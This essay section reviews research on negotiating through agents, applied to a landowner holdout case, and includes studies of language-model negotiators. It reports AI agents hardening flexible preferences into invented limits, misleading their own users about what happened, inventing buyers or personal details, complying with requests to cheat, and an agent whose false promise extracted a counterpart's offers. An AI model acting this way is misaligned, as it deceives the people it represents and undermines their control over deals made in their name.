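In a short summary of the 2018 paper, de Melo and colleagues describe all of this as people making fairer decisions through agents. They count refusing an unfair offer as a fair decision. That is a reasonable use of the word, but a refusal also ends the deal, and under a unanimity rule the chance of losing the deal grows with each person who must agree. Suppose a developer as stingy as the phone buyer has to reach agreement with five owners, and each negotiation succeeds or fails independently. All five would sign about once in 60 attempts at the live sellers' rate of agreement, and about once in 1,550 at the agents' rate.

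The 2017 paper argues that agents should lead to fewer refusals in the long run, presumably because proposers would learn to offer more. That might happen if proposers knew how the agents had been instructed, but in the 2018 experiment, people offered less when dealing with agents.

### What the refusals measure

These papers report whether people accepted one particular bad offer, not the lowest offer they would accept. The results therefore show that more of them had a minimum above 2 or 3 tickets, but not how far above. If programming had raised everyone's minimum from 2 tickets to 5, a developer who offered a decent share would notice no change, but if it had raised it to 12, hardly any deals would go through. The acceptance rates also average the ultimatum game with the impunity game, where refusing is only symbolic because the proposer keeps their share anyway. In the experiment with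 198 people, participants accepted the bad offer 32 per cent of the time in the ultimatum game and 69 per cent in the impunity game.

Refusing an offer in a one-shot ultimatum game also can't bring a better one. Ana refuses 15 because she hopes for 35, whereas the responder who turns down 3 tickets knows that refusing means getting nothing. So the ultimatum experiments measure a holdout's readiness to give up a gain but leave out the hope of being paid more. The phone negotiation is better in this respect, since a seller could reasonably expect a refusal to bring a higher offer. Refusals did raise the offer, though never by more than 30 points a round.

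How far the results apply to Ana depends on whether she thinks 15 is a bad offer. It gives her only 5 of the 30 that she and the developer have to share, a sixth, which is not much better than 3 tickets out of 20. But four neighbours with the same costs have accepted 15 and seem content. If fairness to her means equal treatment among owners, thinking about it in advance should make her accept 15 and refuse 12, but she may well refuse both if she compares herself with the developer.

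The refusals don't fit the argument about Ana's sealed envelope, which implies that secret instructions should be lenient. In these experiments the proposer never saw the instructions before making an offer, but people still wrote tougher instructions than they would have followed in person, and lost tickets as a result.

### Does thinking ahead make people tougher?

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch think the cause is deciding in advance. Someone answering a live offer considers only that offer, whereas someone programming an agent has to consider every offer that might come, wants the answers to be consistent, and falls back on a general rule such as "no unfair splits".

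Good evidence suggests that people behave differently because they state their decisions in advance, not because they use a machine. In the experiment with 300 people, a third group wrote down their answers to every possible offer in advance, without an agent, and accepted the bad offer 46 per cent of the time, almost the same rate as the group with agents. In the 2017 experiment, a third group gave their instructions to another person instead of a computer and accepted 38 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent for computer agents. Katz and Kraus cite Oosterbeek and colleagues' analysis of 37 papers on the ultimatum game, which also found that when people state their decisions in advance, proposers offer more and responders refuse more.

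Thinking ahead may not always raise the minimum offer people will accept, though. The students who programmed agents for Katz and Kraus had also thought ahead, at home and in their own time, and more of them concluded that they should take the points. De Melo and colleagues themselves cite a study by Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon in which programming an agent moved people's decisions closer to game theory, under which a player should accept any offer better than nothing. Reflection might lead some people to reject a bad offer on principle and others to calculate that they should accept it.

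Katz and Kraus suggest a few reasons why their result differs. Someone who writes down answers in advance may want to look proud, whereas a programmer feels less anger because the program receives the insulting offer. They add that the money in an ultimatum game is there for both players, so an uneven split looks plainly unfair, while giving away chips is ordinary bargaining. This last point seems the most useful. Half is the obvious standard in the ultimatum game, and a person who thinks for longer will probably think of it. Colored Trails has no such standard, but a computer science student can calculate what to do. Selling land involves a bit of both an obvious standard and a calculation.

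Some of the agents' firmness may also have come from principals who expected much better offers. The phone sellers who trained an agent looked through sample offers worth as much as 470 points, while the live sellers saw nothing better than 160. Likewise, 2 tickets probably look worse in a list that runs up to 20.

*Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) describes what appears to be the same experiment on offers and explains the result by social image. An agent represents its owner in repeated encounters, so the owner has a reason to make it behave well. The 2018 paper sets this explanation aside because the participants were anonymous. Social image might matter a great deal to landowners on the same street, who are not anonymous.

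### The air conditioner and the common good

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch then applied the idea to self-driving cars in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019). The USC Institute for Creative Technologies reports 1,225 participants in *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People* describes the first experiment. Each of 96 people played with three others and had to choose whether to turn on the air conditioning when their car stopped. Air conditioning made the passenger more comfortable but wasted energy, which hurt everyone. Half chose in the moment, and the other half programmed the car beforehand. Over ten rounds, those who programmed the car were more likely to leave the air conditioning off.

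Gratch said the result surprised the team because earlier work on human intermediaries had led them to expect representatives to make people more selfish. The team attributes the result to programming, which they say makes selfish short-term rewards less salient. Pacific Standard reports that the difference persisted when participants could change their minds at any time, so it doesn't seem to depend on locking people into their first decision. This matters for agents because a principal can usually rewrite an agent's instructions.

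The greater cooperation among people who used agents in the driving game may not carry over to land deals, because no player in that game could block the others. A person who turned on the air conditioning was free-riding on three others, who could still save energy. In a land deal, the tempting short-term reward is the money on offer. If programming an agent makes the sure gain of 5 less vivid to Ana, she should find it easier to refuse. The same change in attention could make her more cooperative about saving energy but less willing to sign. This is only an inference, but it would account for both the driving results and the refusals of unfair offers.

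A closer parallel to a shared project is a game in which a group risks a collective loss if its members contribute too little. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that participants cooperated more, and groups succeeded more often, when decisions were delegated to artificial agents. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. Participants also wrongly believed that agents would contribute less than people. A similar mistake could cause harm among landowners, because an owner who expects her neighbours' agents to be greedy has a reason to make her own agent greedy first. Katz and Kraus found a hint of this wariness in programs written by students. About 24 per cent of those written to face other programs would break some of their agreements, compared with 5 per cent of those written to face people.

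### What people think of a refusal by a language model

If people were more forgiving of a refusal that came from software, an agent would spare Ana more of the embarrassment of holding out. Niszczota and Antoniou (*Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, 2026) asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how appropriate various decisions were when a person made them and when a language model made them for that person. They paid participants extra for matching the most common answer, in order to measure shared standards rather than private opinions.

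The British participants rated ways of dividing £10 when the recipient had no say. They thought an equal split was best whether a person or a language model made it, but they judged the model more harshly for eight of the eleven possible splits, including every split that favoured its principal. The gap was largest when the recipient got £4, at about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The American participants, who rated refusals in the ultimatum game, found it about as appropriate for a language model to refuse an offer on someone's behalf as for the person to refuse it. They showed slight signs of disapproval when a model refused very low offers, but these disappeared once Niszczota and Antoniou corrected for multiple comparisons.

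So Ana probably wouldn't attract extra blame by leaving the refusal to her agent. She probably wouldn't escape blame either, since participants didn't rate the model's refusals as more acceptable than a person's. But they were rating refusals that cost one proposer some money. They weren't asked about a refusal that also costs four neighbours the 5 each would have gained, and people might judge that quite differently.

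It may matter more if the developer uses an agent as well. The participants thought a low offer from a language model deserved refusal no more than the same offer from a person, though they were readier to excuse someone for refusing a generous offer from a model. But Niszczota and Antoniou also cite an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues (2025) in which people raised the lowest offer they would accept when it came from a language model. That experiment measured the minimum directly, which the earlier studies did not, but it tested how people respond to a machine's offers rather than how they refuse through a machine. De Melo and colleagues had found no such difference with their simpler agents. People seem to feel more strongly about offers from language models than they did about offers from a script, or at least to act on those feelings more.

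### Dishonesty at one remove

An agent can lie as well as refuse. Köbis and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*). Participants saw a die roll, reported the result, and were paid more for higher numbers, so they could earn more by lying. About 95 per cent of those who reported for themselves were honest.

Other participants had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended heavily on how they instructed it. When they had to write a rule for each roll, so that lying meant specifying that a 2 should be reported as a 6, for example, about three quarters stayed honest. When they chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from, about half did. When they only had to set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, and so could ask for profit without spelling out a lie, 12 to 16 per cent did.

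In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. They did not always ask the models to cheat more than they asked people to. Human agents usually refused instructions to cheat as much as possible, whereas the models usually complied. Adding warnings to the models' prompts reduced compliance but generally did not eliminate it. The models were several generations older than those of late 2026, so compliance rates may have changed considerably. The finding about people's instructions is probably less dated because it doesn't depend on the model.

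This is relevant to feigned objections. Ana might decide against typing "tell him the dust will ruin my workshop, although it won't", but she can type "get me the best price you can" without ever deciding whether to lie. A human lawyer given the same vague instruction might not make up the claim about the dust, or might at least call her first.

The die game can't show how often any of this would happen in a negotiation, because nobody in it bargains. Falsely reporting a 6 always earned the money, whereas a false story about dust has to persuade a developer who can measure it and who may abandon the project if he believes it. Ana also has more to lose than a stranger reporting a die roll, since she has to keep living next to the people whose deal she might wreck. But the die game allowed only one kind of lie, a wrong number, while a language model arguing over a price can tell many kinds,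 and Ana might never find out which ones it told.

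## People who wrote instructions for language-model negotiators

The older experiments used code and forms, but a language model has to interpret an instruction such as "drive a hard bargain" and keep following it while another model argues back, so Ana's agent might not pursue the high price she wants. Three studies published in 2025 and 2026 recorded the deals that such agents reached after people instructed them in ordinary language. Every negotiation was between two parties, so the studies mainly help answer whether bargaining harder gets a better deal.

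### One car and many playbooks

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), the economists Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would haggle over a used 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000, so any price in between left both better off. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for selling and another for buying. The instructions had to be a "strategic playbook" that would still work if the figures changed, and participants could run unlimited practice negotiations before submitting them. Their bonus was the average of what their two agents gained, divided by 1,000, so someone whose agents took the whole $4,000 in both roles would have earned $4.

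For comparison, people also bargained over the same car directly. They exchanged offers in real time until one side accepted or the rounds ran out.

The results varied at least as much as when people bargained directly, even though the bonus gave everyone the same goal and all the participants were instructing language models. Imas and colleagues also matched each agent with many counterparts, which separates the influence of the person who instructed it from the effect of which counterparts it happened to face. Who wrote the instructions mattered as much as the information and code the agents shared, and often more.

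The writers' measured traits, such as gender and personality, explained about 17 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The agents knew nothing about the writers, so these traits could only have affected outcomes through the wording of the instructions. A numerical summary of the text explained 63 per cent, although a summary with that much detail can fit some of the variation by chance. Some traits had the opposite effect from the one they had in direct bargaining, so people who get good terms in person do not always get them through an agent. A landowner who concedes easily in person might still write tough instructions. Imas and colleagues call the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency", and they found that people differ a lot in it.

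Outcomes clustered at an even split and at a gain of zero, which is what both sides get if they fail to agree. This suggests that being greedy is risky. An agent that insists on $3,000 of the $4,000 must succeed more than two-thirds of the time to do better on average than one that always gets half.

Variation between agents may matter more under a unanimity rule than in a car sale, because the most demanding party can block the plan. Suppose the developer offers each of the five owners 18. If the minimum each would accept varies evenly between 12 and 18, all of them sign. If it varies evenly between 10 and 20, the average is still 15, but each owner signs 80 per cent of the time and all five sign only 33 per cent of the time. Agents could therefore make holdouts more common without raising the average demand. The car experiment gives only modest support for this, since the agents' results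 were not much more spread out than people's.

### A market among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared people who asked their agents to bargain aggressively with people who did not. For a week in December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude, Anthropic's language model, trade their belongings. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. Their answers became the instructions for a personal agent with $100 to spend. One man asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so at length. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and nobody could intervene.

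Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel, and the employees exchanged goods based on the deals in only one. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Every agent in that market and one other ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the remaining two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

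One employee wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", while another told his agent to negotiate hard and start with lowball offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which people had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Items from the aggressive sellers sold for roughly $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which accounts for almost all of the difference. After adjusting for this, Anthropic estimated an effect of $0.95 (p = 0.275), meaning that a gap at least that large would appear in more than a quarter of such experiments even if the instructions made no difference. Aggressive instructions changed the chance of selling an item by an estimated 5.2 percentage points (p = 0.43), and aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more (p = 0.778). None of these effects is statistically significant.

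The stronger model made a clearer difference. In the two mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Opus got $3.64 more on average for 44 items that it sold in one of these markets and Haiku sold in the other. Across all four markets, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more for the same item and saved buyers $2.45. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

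The people with the weaker model did not notice. Participants rated the deals on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had represented them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. A landowner with a weak agent might accept 15 and never learn that a better one would have got her 20.

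The studies differ on how much the model matters. Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference, while Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes retail negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more. The model may matter less when its principal has written and tested a full playbook than when it works only from a short interview, but no one seems to have tested this.

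### What 69 colleagues can rule out

Anthropic concluded that model quality mattered much more than instructions. That may be true, but the experiment was too small to establish it. The published p-values imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −$0.75 to +$2.65 for the adjusted effect of aggressive instructions on sellers' prices. For buyers, the interval runs from saving about $3.30 per item to paying about $4.45 more. The stronger model was worth roughly $2.50 to each side, so an instruction to be tough could have been worth about as much as the better model, and the experiment might have missed it.

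The sellers' figure is also hard to interpret. In its notes, Anthropic describes the outcome as the share the agent captured of the gap between the asking price and the minimum price, but gives the result in dollars.

The comparison is also weak because people chose their own bargaining style, whereas Anthropic assigned the models at random. The people who wanted a tough agent may have had better things to sell. Half the items sold for $12 or less, so a $26 gap in asking prices probably partly reflects differences between the items, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

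However, part of the gap may reflect ambition, in which case the adjustment removes some of the effect that matters most here. People who want more for their property usually express that as a price. Suppose Ana tells her agent to ask for 35, while a neighbour tells his to ask for 18 and be ruthless. Adjusting for the asking price shows whether ruthlessness helps at a given price, but leaves out the effect of the 17 difference between their demands. The unadjusted $6 includes the effect of asking for more, but mixes it with the effect of owning better goods. Separating the two would require an experiment in which people set prices for identical items, with some using an agent and others negotiating for themselves. Project Deal had no group that sold in person, so it can't show whether people ask for more through an agent.

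A general instruction to be tough probably doesn't have a huge effect in a market like this one, because the experiment would have detected a saving of $10 an item for buyers. But the participants had few reasons to hold out. They were volunteers who were spending money from their employer and would meet to hand over the goods, and their employer's models represented both sides. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive.

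An agent arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog apologised for its slow reply and said life had been busy with "moving into my new place". Anthropic says the agents confabulated details in this exchange, and suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The excuse was harmless, but an agent that invents a house move could also feign an objection by inventing a workshop that cannot tolerate dust, even if Ana never asked it to lie.

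### A tournament of negotiators

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues ran a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In a preliminary round, they negotiated over a used table. In the final round, 197 agents each negotiated with all the others over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. The competition produced 180,098 negotiations. The judging rewarded agents for what they gained, for increasing the total value of a deal, for making a good impression and for finishing quickly.

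The chair negotiation is the easiest to compare with Ana's. The buyer could get a similar chair from a store for $120, and the seller could sell this one back to the store for $40. Any price in between would have benefited both, but about 32 per cent of the negotiations ended without a deal. If a developer needed five deals and each negotiation was independent, all five would succeed only about 15 per cent of the time.

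Vaccaro and colleagues wanted to know which instructions led to these failures. They had another language model score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests). A researcher scored a fifth of the sets by hand and largely agreed with the model's scores. Instructions could score high on both. An agent called Therapist 2.0, whose author told it to show boundless empathy and use everything it learned to get a better price, scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance.

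| Negotiation | Share ending in a deal | Effect of warmer instructions | Effect of more dominant instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 75% | More deals and a higher average gain, but less gained per deal | No clear effect on deals or gains |
| Chair | 68% | More deals and a higher average gain | Higher gains, no clear effect on deals |
| Employment contract | 69% | More deals and a higher average gain, but less gained per deal | Slightly more gained per deal, no clear effect on deals |
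| Rental contract | 63% | More deals and a higher average gain, but less gained per deal | No clear effect on deals or gains |

The average gains include failed negotiations as well as successful ones, so warm agents could come out ahead despite getting worse terms. For the chair, 50 more points of warmth was associated with a very roughly ten percentage point higher chance of a deal.

Walsh's article for MIT's business school, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that aggressive agents were more likely to cause an impasse. The 2025 analysis suggests that this was mostly because they were cold, since an agent's own dominance had no significant effect on the chance of a deal in any of the four negotiations. The evidence from the table negotiation is a little less clear, because deals there were less likely when the counterpart was dominant. But a firm agent could generally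 avoid losing deals by being pleasant.

In the chair negotiation, an extra 50 points of dominance brought an agent about $3 more on average, compared with a typical gain of about $28. But the same increase in the other side's dominance cost it about $2.50, so if both sides had become more dominant, the two effects would nearly have cancelled out. Coldness was worse because it prevented deals. By the same estimates, if both sides had cut their warmth by 50 points, each would have lost about $7.50 per negotiation.

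After seeing how their agents had done in the preliminary round, the 157 people who entered both rounds made them less warm and more dominant on average. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure caused the change. If landowners react the same way to feedback about their neighbours' terms, their agents will get harsher over time, even though all the landowners would do better if no one's agent did.

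### Manner and firmness

The dominance score measures what the instructions emphasise, so instructions with a low score can still produce an agent that refuses to concede. One entrant wrote only "Be the worst negotiator possible", which scored zero for both warmth and dominance. In a published example, the resulting agent behaved as a holdout. It demanded $200 for the chair, ignored every request to lower the price and lost the sale.

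Another agent, modelled on Donald Trump's *The Art of the Deal*, scored 100 for dominance and zero for warmth. It was instructed to lie, manipulate and never show weakness. In the published example, a buyer offered it $125 for a chair, which was more than the store charged. The agent refused, insisted on $140 and revealed how badly it needed the deal by telling the buyer twice that the store would give it only $40. The buyer left, and the agent lost the extra $85 it would have made by selling to the buyer instead of the store.

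An agent called Inject+Voss used something closer to a commitment tactic. It normally accepted an offer only after the other side had repeated it five times. It also asked its counterpart to list its next two offers and its best and final one, falsely promising that it would not be able to see them. In one negotiation, the buyer's agent listed $100, $110 and $120, and Inject+Voss accepted the $120, which gave it the entire surplus. It was among the best agents at claiming value, but in the bottom 4 per cent for the impression it left.

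This trick would be valuable to a holdout. Ana can't tell whether the developer would rather pay 35 than abandon the project, and a wrong guess costs her the 5 she could have had. If his agent reveals that he has 40 left after paying the others, she doesn't have to guess. Newer models may be harder to fool than GPT-4o-mini, but one careless mistake by the developer would be enough to give her that figure.

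The overall winner, NegoMate, wrote a detailed plan before each negotiation. It reached a deal 81 per cent of the time and still claimed more value than 93 per cent of the agents. In one example, it set a minimum price of $100 for the chair in its private notes, although its fallback was $40. Nobody had given it that limit, and language models can also present such invented limits to the other side as their principal's own.

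### When the other side cannot walk away

These negotiators could usually trade with someone else. In Project Deal, a seller who refused an offer lost one sale, and the buyer could spend the money on another of the 500 items. A seller in such a market has no veto over a common plan, so refusing an offer gives them no power over anyone else's deals. Even if tough instructions truly had no effect there, they might work for the last landowner whose agreement a developer needs.

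The car and chair negotiations are somewhat closer to Ana's case, since either side could block the deal. But the buyer could always go to a dealer or a store instead, whereas the developer has no substitute for a property in the middle of his site. A harsh agent may therefore do its principal less harm in Ana's case. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers of the competition, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, cite an experiment by Sinaceur and Tiedens in which anger won concessions, but only from people with poor alternatives. They regard the best mix of warmth and dominance as an open question, and expect it to depend on who holds the power.

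For a principal who wants to hold out, the evidence favours naming a high price and having the agent stay friendly while it insists. In one published negotiation, Therapist 2.0 opened at $150 for a chair and came down slowly, thanking the buyer or sympathising with him each time. The buyer's agent agreed to $126 and a small cushion, although the store charged $120. Stanford HAI describes a similar lapse, in which an agent paid $900 for a phone when its principal had hoped to spend $500. If the developer's agent concedes that easily, a friendly holdout could get more from it than the project can afford.

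The same weakness makes an agent less useful to Ana, who would benefit from a high demand only if her agent kept to it. An agent that can go $400 over its principal's budget may also lower its demand from 35 back to 15 when the developer's agent is charming in return.

Friendliness also doesn't make demands compatible. In the chair negotiation, a warm agent had to satisfy only one counterpart, and the two of them had $80 to divide. If the five landowners' agents each ask politely for 35 from a project worth 100, their demands still total 175.

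## What language-model agents do with a flexible preference

Suppose Ana tells her agent that she would like 20 for her consent but could live with 12. The developer offers 15, which the agent could accept, but it replies that Ana cannot go below 20. This is preference hardening, in which an agent presents its principal's flexible preference to the other side as a fixed limit. The claim resembles one of Schelling's commitments, except that Ana has not bound herself to anything and may not know what her agent wrote. If the developer believes the claim, his plan has a holdout, even though Ana never asked her agent to hold out.

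### A user on call

In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do this. They ran 11,200 negotiations between pairs of agents, using eight models that included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The seven games included selling a bicycle, dividing $100 and dividing camping supplies. In half the runs, each agent received a written description of its principal's preferences and then negotiated alone. In the other half, one of the two agents could consult a user, which was another language model playing a person with the same preferences.

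The user gave instructions before the talks began. After that, the agent could make an offer, accept the other side's offer or ask the user a private question. The user could not see the two agents' messages to each other, but had to approve any deal before it became final. In most of the games, both sides got nothing if time ran out.

Agents with a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average. The gain was 36 per cent in a simple sale and 26 per cent in the division of $100, where the two sides compete for a single sum. There was no gain in the two games where players divide several kinds of goods and can both benefit by trading what they value least. Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7 per cent, which could be due to chance. The opposing agent never had a user in these runs. In a sale the buyer loses whatever the seller gains, so the 36 per cent is an advantage over an agent without a user and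 could not persist if both sides had one.

Like the human representatives in psychology studies, the agents conceded more slowly when they had someone to answer to. Pan and colleagues tracked three aspects of the agents' bargaining and how closely each correlated with payouts. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Change when the agent had a user | Correlation with payout |
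|---|---|---|
| Opening offer | More aggressive by 0.30 standard deviations | 0.39 |
| Average concession | Smaller by 0.37 standard deviations | 0.18 |
| Preference hardening | 17.35% of runs, up from 2.92% | 0.08 |

The study compares an agent with an interactive user to one without. It doesn't test people bargaining without an agent, so it can't show whether Ana would get more through one than by talking to the developer herself. It does help answer whether an agent presses harder than its principal told it to.

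The higher payouts came from the user's advice. When the user only passed on the written preferences, answered every later question with "I'll leave it to you" and approved whatever came back, the gain disappeared. When the user gave proper instructions at the start and then went passive, the gain was 7 per cent. These users gave good advice. In one published transcript, the user tells its agent to open with a strong but negotiable proposal and says which goods to give up first. Real people's advice would probably be more uneven, as it was when Imas and colleagues had people write instructions for selling a car.

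### Limits that nobody set

In one run, the user named a figure, called it "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and warned the agent against making up a tougher limit. The agent then told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable".

The users did not cause this, because Pan and colleagues had instructed them never to turn a target into a strict limit. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts and marked the cases of hardening. Its labels agreed well with a researcher's hand annotations of 20 negotiations, but that is a small sample for checking something that happens in a minority of runs.

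Part of the rise from 2.92 to 17.35 per cent may have occurred because users gave agents a target to misrepresent. In the division of $100, an agent without a user had only a preference for more money, whereas a user could suggest aiming for a certain figure. Agents with a user also made more offers, 5.0 on average against 2.9, which gave them more chances to harden a preference. But the extra offers explain little of the rise. Without a user, agents hardened a preference about once per 100 offers, and at that rate five offers would produce hardening in only about 5 per cent of runs.

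Hardening a flexible preference did agents little good (correlation 0.08). One likely reason is that an agent can claim to be firm without penalty, and the other side can test the claim. In a published division of $100, one agent offered $41 twice and called the second its "closing offer", but the deal closed at $43.

A more worrying possibility is that hardening could raise the price in some runs and destroy the deal in others, with the two effects cancelling out in the average payout, which includes failed negotiations. Two people bargaining might accept that risk, but with five owners, a failed deal would also deprive the four who never hardened their positions of their gains.

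The user's right to approve deals gives little protection against this. The user can reject a deal that the agent should have refused, but if Ana's agent turns down 15 on its own, she has no deal to approve.

Agents can also present a flexible preference as a fixed one when they report back to their own users. In one run, two campers were dividing food, water and firewood, and an agent told its user that a deal worth 16 points "falls short of your acceptable minimum of 19 points". The user's written preferences contained no such minimum, and the user would get only 5 points if the two failed to agree. The agent recommended holding out, and the user refused the deal. If Ana's agent told her that 15 was below her minimum, she might come to believe it.

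Agents misled their own users in other ways in 14.3 per cent of runs. One user told its agent to propose $42 and to accept $43 only if the other side refused. The agent accepted $43 without ever proposing $42, then reported that the other side had "held firm". The rate ranged from 50 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, so Ana's choice of model could matter a great deal. Letting users read the agents' messages to each other did not reduce the rate.

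Agents also made false or misleading statements to the other side more often, in 5.5 per cent of runs with a user compared with 2.6 per cent without one. Some threatened to turn to buyers who did not exist. In Ana's case, this would mean feigning an alternative, which is similar to feigning an objection. None of this misconduct was related to higher payouts.

Much of this behaviour persisted even when the user was passive. Agents misled the passive user in 8.6 per cent of runs and the other side in 3.7 per cent, although they earned no more than agents without a user. So an agent may behave worse when it has a user, even one who contributes nothing. Pan and colleagues report no hardening rate for the passive user, so it is unclear whether having someone to answer to is enough to make an agent harden preferences, or whether that person has to say something first.

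### From one agent to ten

Even if the rate of hardening is modest, the chance that at least one agent hardens a preference grows with the number of people who must consent. The formula is the same as for the chance that at least one owner blocks a plan. For ten parties, the chance is 1 − 0.9708^10, or about 26 per cent, at the rate without a user, and 1 − 0.8265^10, or about 85 per cent, at the rate with a user. For Ana and her four neighbours, the figures are 14 and 61 per cent.

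This is an illustration, not a forecast. Both rates come from two-party negotiations, and nobody knows how often the same models would harden a preference when negotiating with nine others. Agents built on the same model may also behave alike. Most importantly, the plan can still succeed after an agent hardens a preference, because the developer may ignore the claim, the agent may back down, or there may be enough money to pay.

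Whether agents that overstate their owners' minimums block a deal depends heavily on how much the project is worth. Suppose all five owners would like 20 and could live with 12. The developer offers 15, but has to pay 20 to any owner whose agent calls 20 the minimum. If the project is worth 100, he could pay all five owners 20, although he would have nothing left. If it is worth only 82, he could afford to pay 20 to one owner but not two. The chance that at least two agents call 20 the minimum is 0.8 per cent at the lower rate and 21 per cent at the higher one. The five owners' true costs still total only 50, so each of those failures would be an impasse.

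### Agents that give way

Other experiments suggest that language models make poor holdouts because they agree too readily. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game for stakes of $10 to $10,000. Each model proposed splits and, in separate runs, stated the smallest share that a responder should accept.

| Model | Average share offered | Average minimum share |
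|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

Two of the models were more generous than human proposers, who typically offer 40 to 50 per cent. Mistral once advised a human proposer to keep $1 out of $10. Many of the models' explanations cited rejection as the main risk and larger offers as a way to avoid it. Avoiding rejection is sensible in a game with one offer, but a holdout has to be willing to risk it.

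The developer's offer of 15 gives Ana a sixth of what they have to share. By these averages, four of the six models would accept it. After adjusting for the stake and the type of proposer, Araujo and Uhlig found that five of the six set a lower minimum when responding for a person than when responding for themselves, while the small Llama model asked for about 30 percentage points more. As proposers, however, four of the six offered less when advising a person, so a developer's agent might well be stingier than Ana's.

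Some of this may reflect the models' training data. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), GPT-4 accepted almost any positive offer in the standard ultimatum game and sometimes named the game in its reasoning, but it did not fully apply the same logic when the game had one more turn. A model trained on text saying that responders should accept anything above zero may follow that rule in a textbook game and still haggle over land. Araujo and Uhlig's models were also mostly small, and well behind the best models of late 2026.

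Real bargaining gives an agent more room to use what it knows. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of one model, Qwen3-235B, negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, colour and warranty. In some runs, one side received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. A shrewd seller who learns that the buyer badly wants an SUV should ask a higher price for one.

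On a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the best possible deal, sellers who had the list of the buyer's priorities scored 0.40, down from 0.45 without it. Their buyers' scores rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The sellers understood the list, since their reasoning identified the buyer's priorities early and mostly correctly. But they used it to decide what to give the buyer, and didn't get a noticeably higher price in return. Making the agents plan each offer as an explicit trade, with something to give and something to ask for, did not produce more efficient deals.

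A holdout must be able to exploit an advantage, a skill these sellers lacked. Ana's agent could recognise that the developer cannot build without her and still respond by being helpful. Yet being helpful did not guarantee agreement. When only the seller had the list, 22 per cent of negotiations ended without a deal, up from 13 per cent.

Cosentino and colleagues also found that the final price depended far more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about price. Pan and colleagues similarly found that payouts were more closely related to a high opening offer than to hardening. Whether Ana's agent says 35 first seems to matter more than whether it calls 35 her absolute minimum.

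### Training an agent to hold its ground

Eagerness to agree comes partly from training, and different training can reduce it. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that companies train general assistants to be open and agreeable, which makes them weak representatives. The researchers found that leading models routinely abandon a disputed position after a little resistance.

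SocialRL uses reinforcement learning, in which a model negotiates many times and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a higher score. The method was applied to a small model with 4 billion parameters in six kinds of negotiation. For the two price-only kinds, the model first learned from example negotiations. After training, 78 per cent of its opening offers as a buyer were below its target price, up from 3 per cent. In one of the price games, its average share of the available gain rose from 0.17 to 0.84.

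The score in these price games was simply the share of the bargaining range that the agent won. Applied to Ana, whose cost is 10 and who could get at most 40, it would be

(price − 10) / (40 − 10).

A sale at 15 would score 0.17, a sale at 35 would score 0.83, and failing to agree would score 0. Training would therefore favour demanding 35 over accepting 15 whenever the demand worked more than one time in five. Ana would face the same threshold if she cared only about money. The score leaves out the 5 that each of her neighbours loses if the project fails. It also doesn't depend on whether a final offer is true, so training would reward bluffing if bluffing raised the price.

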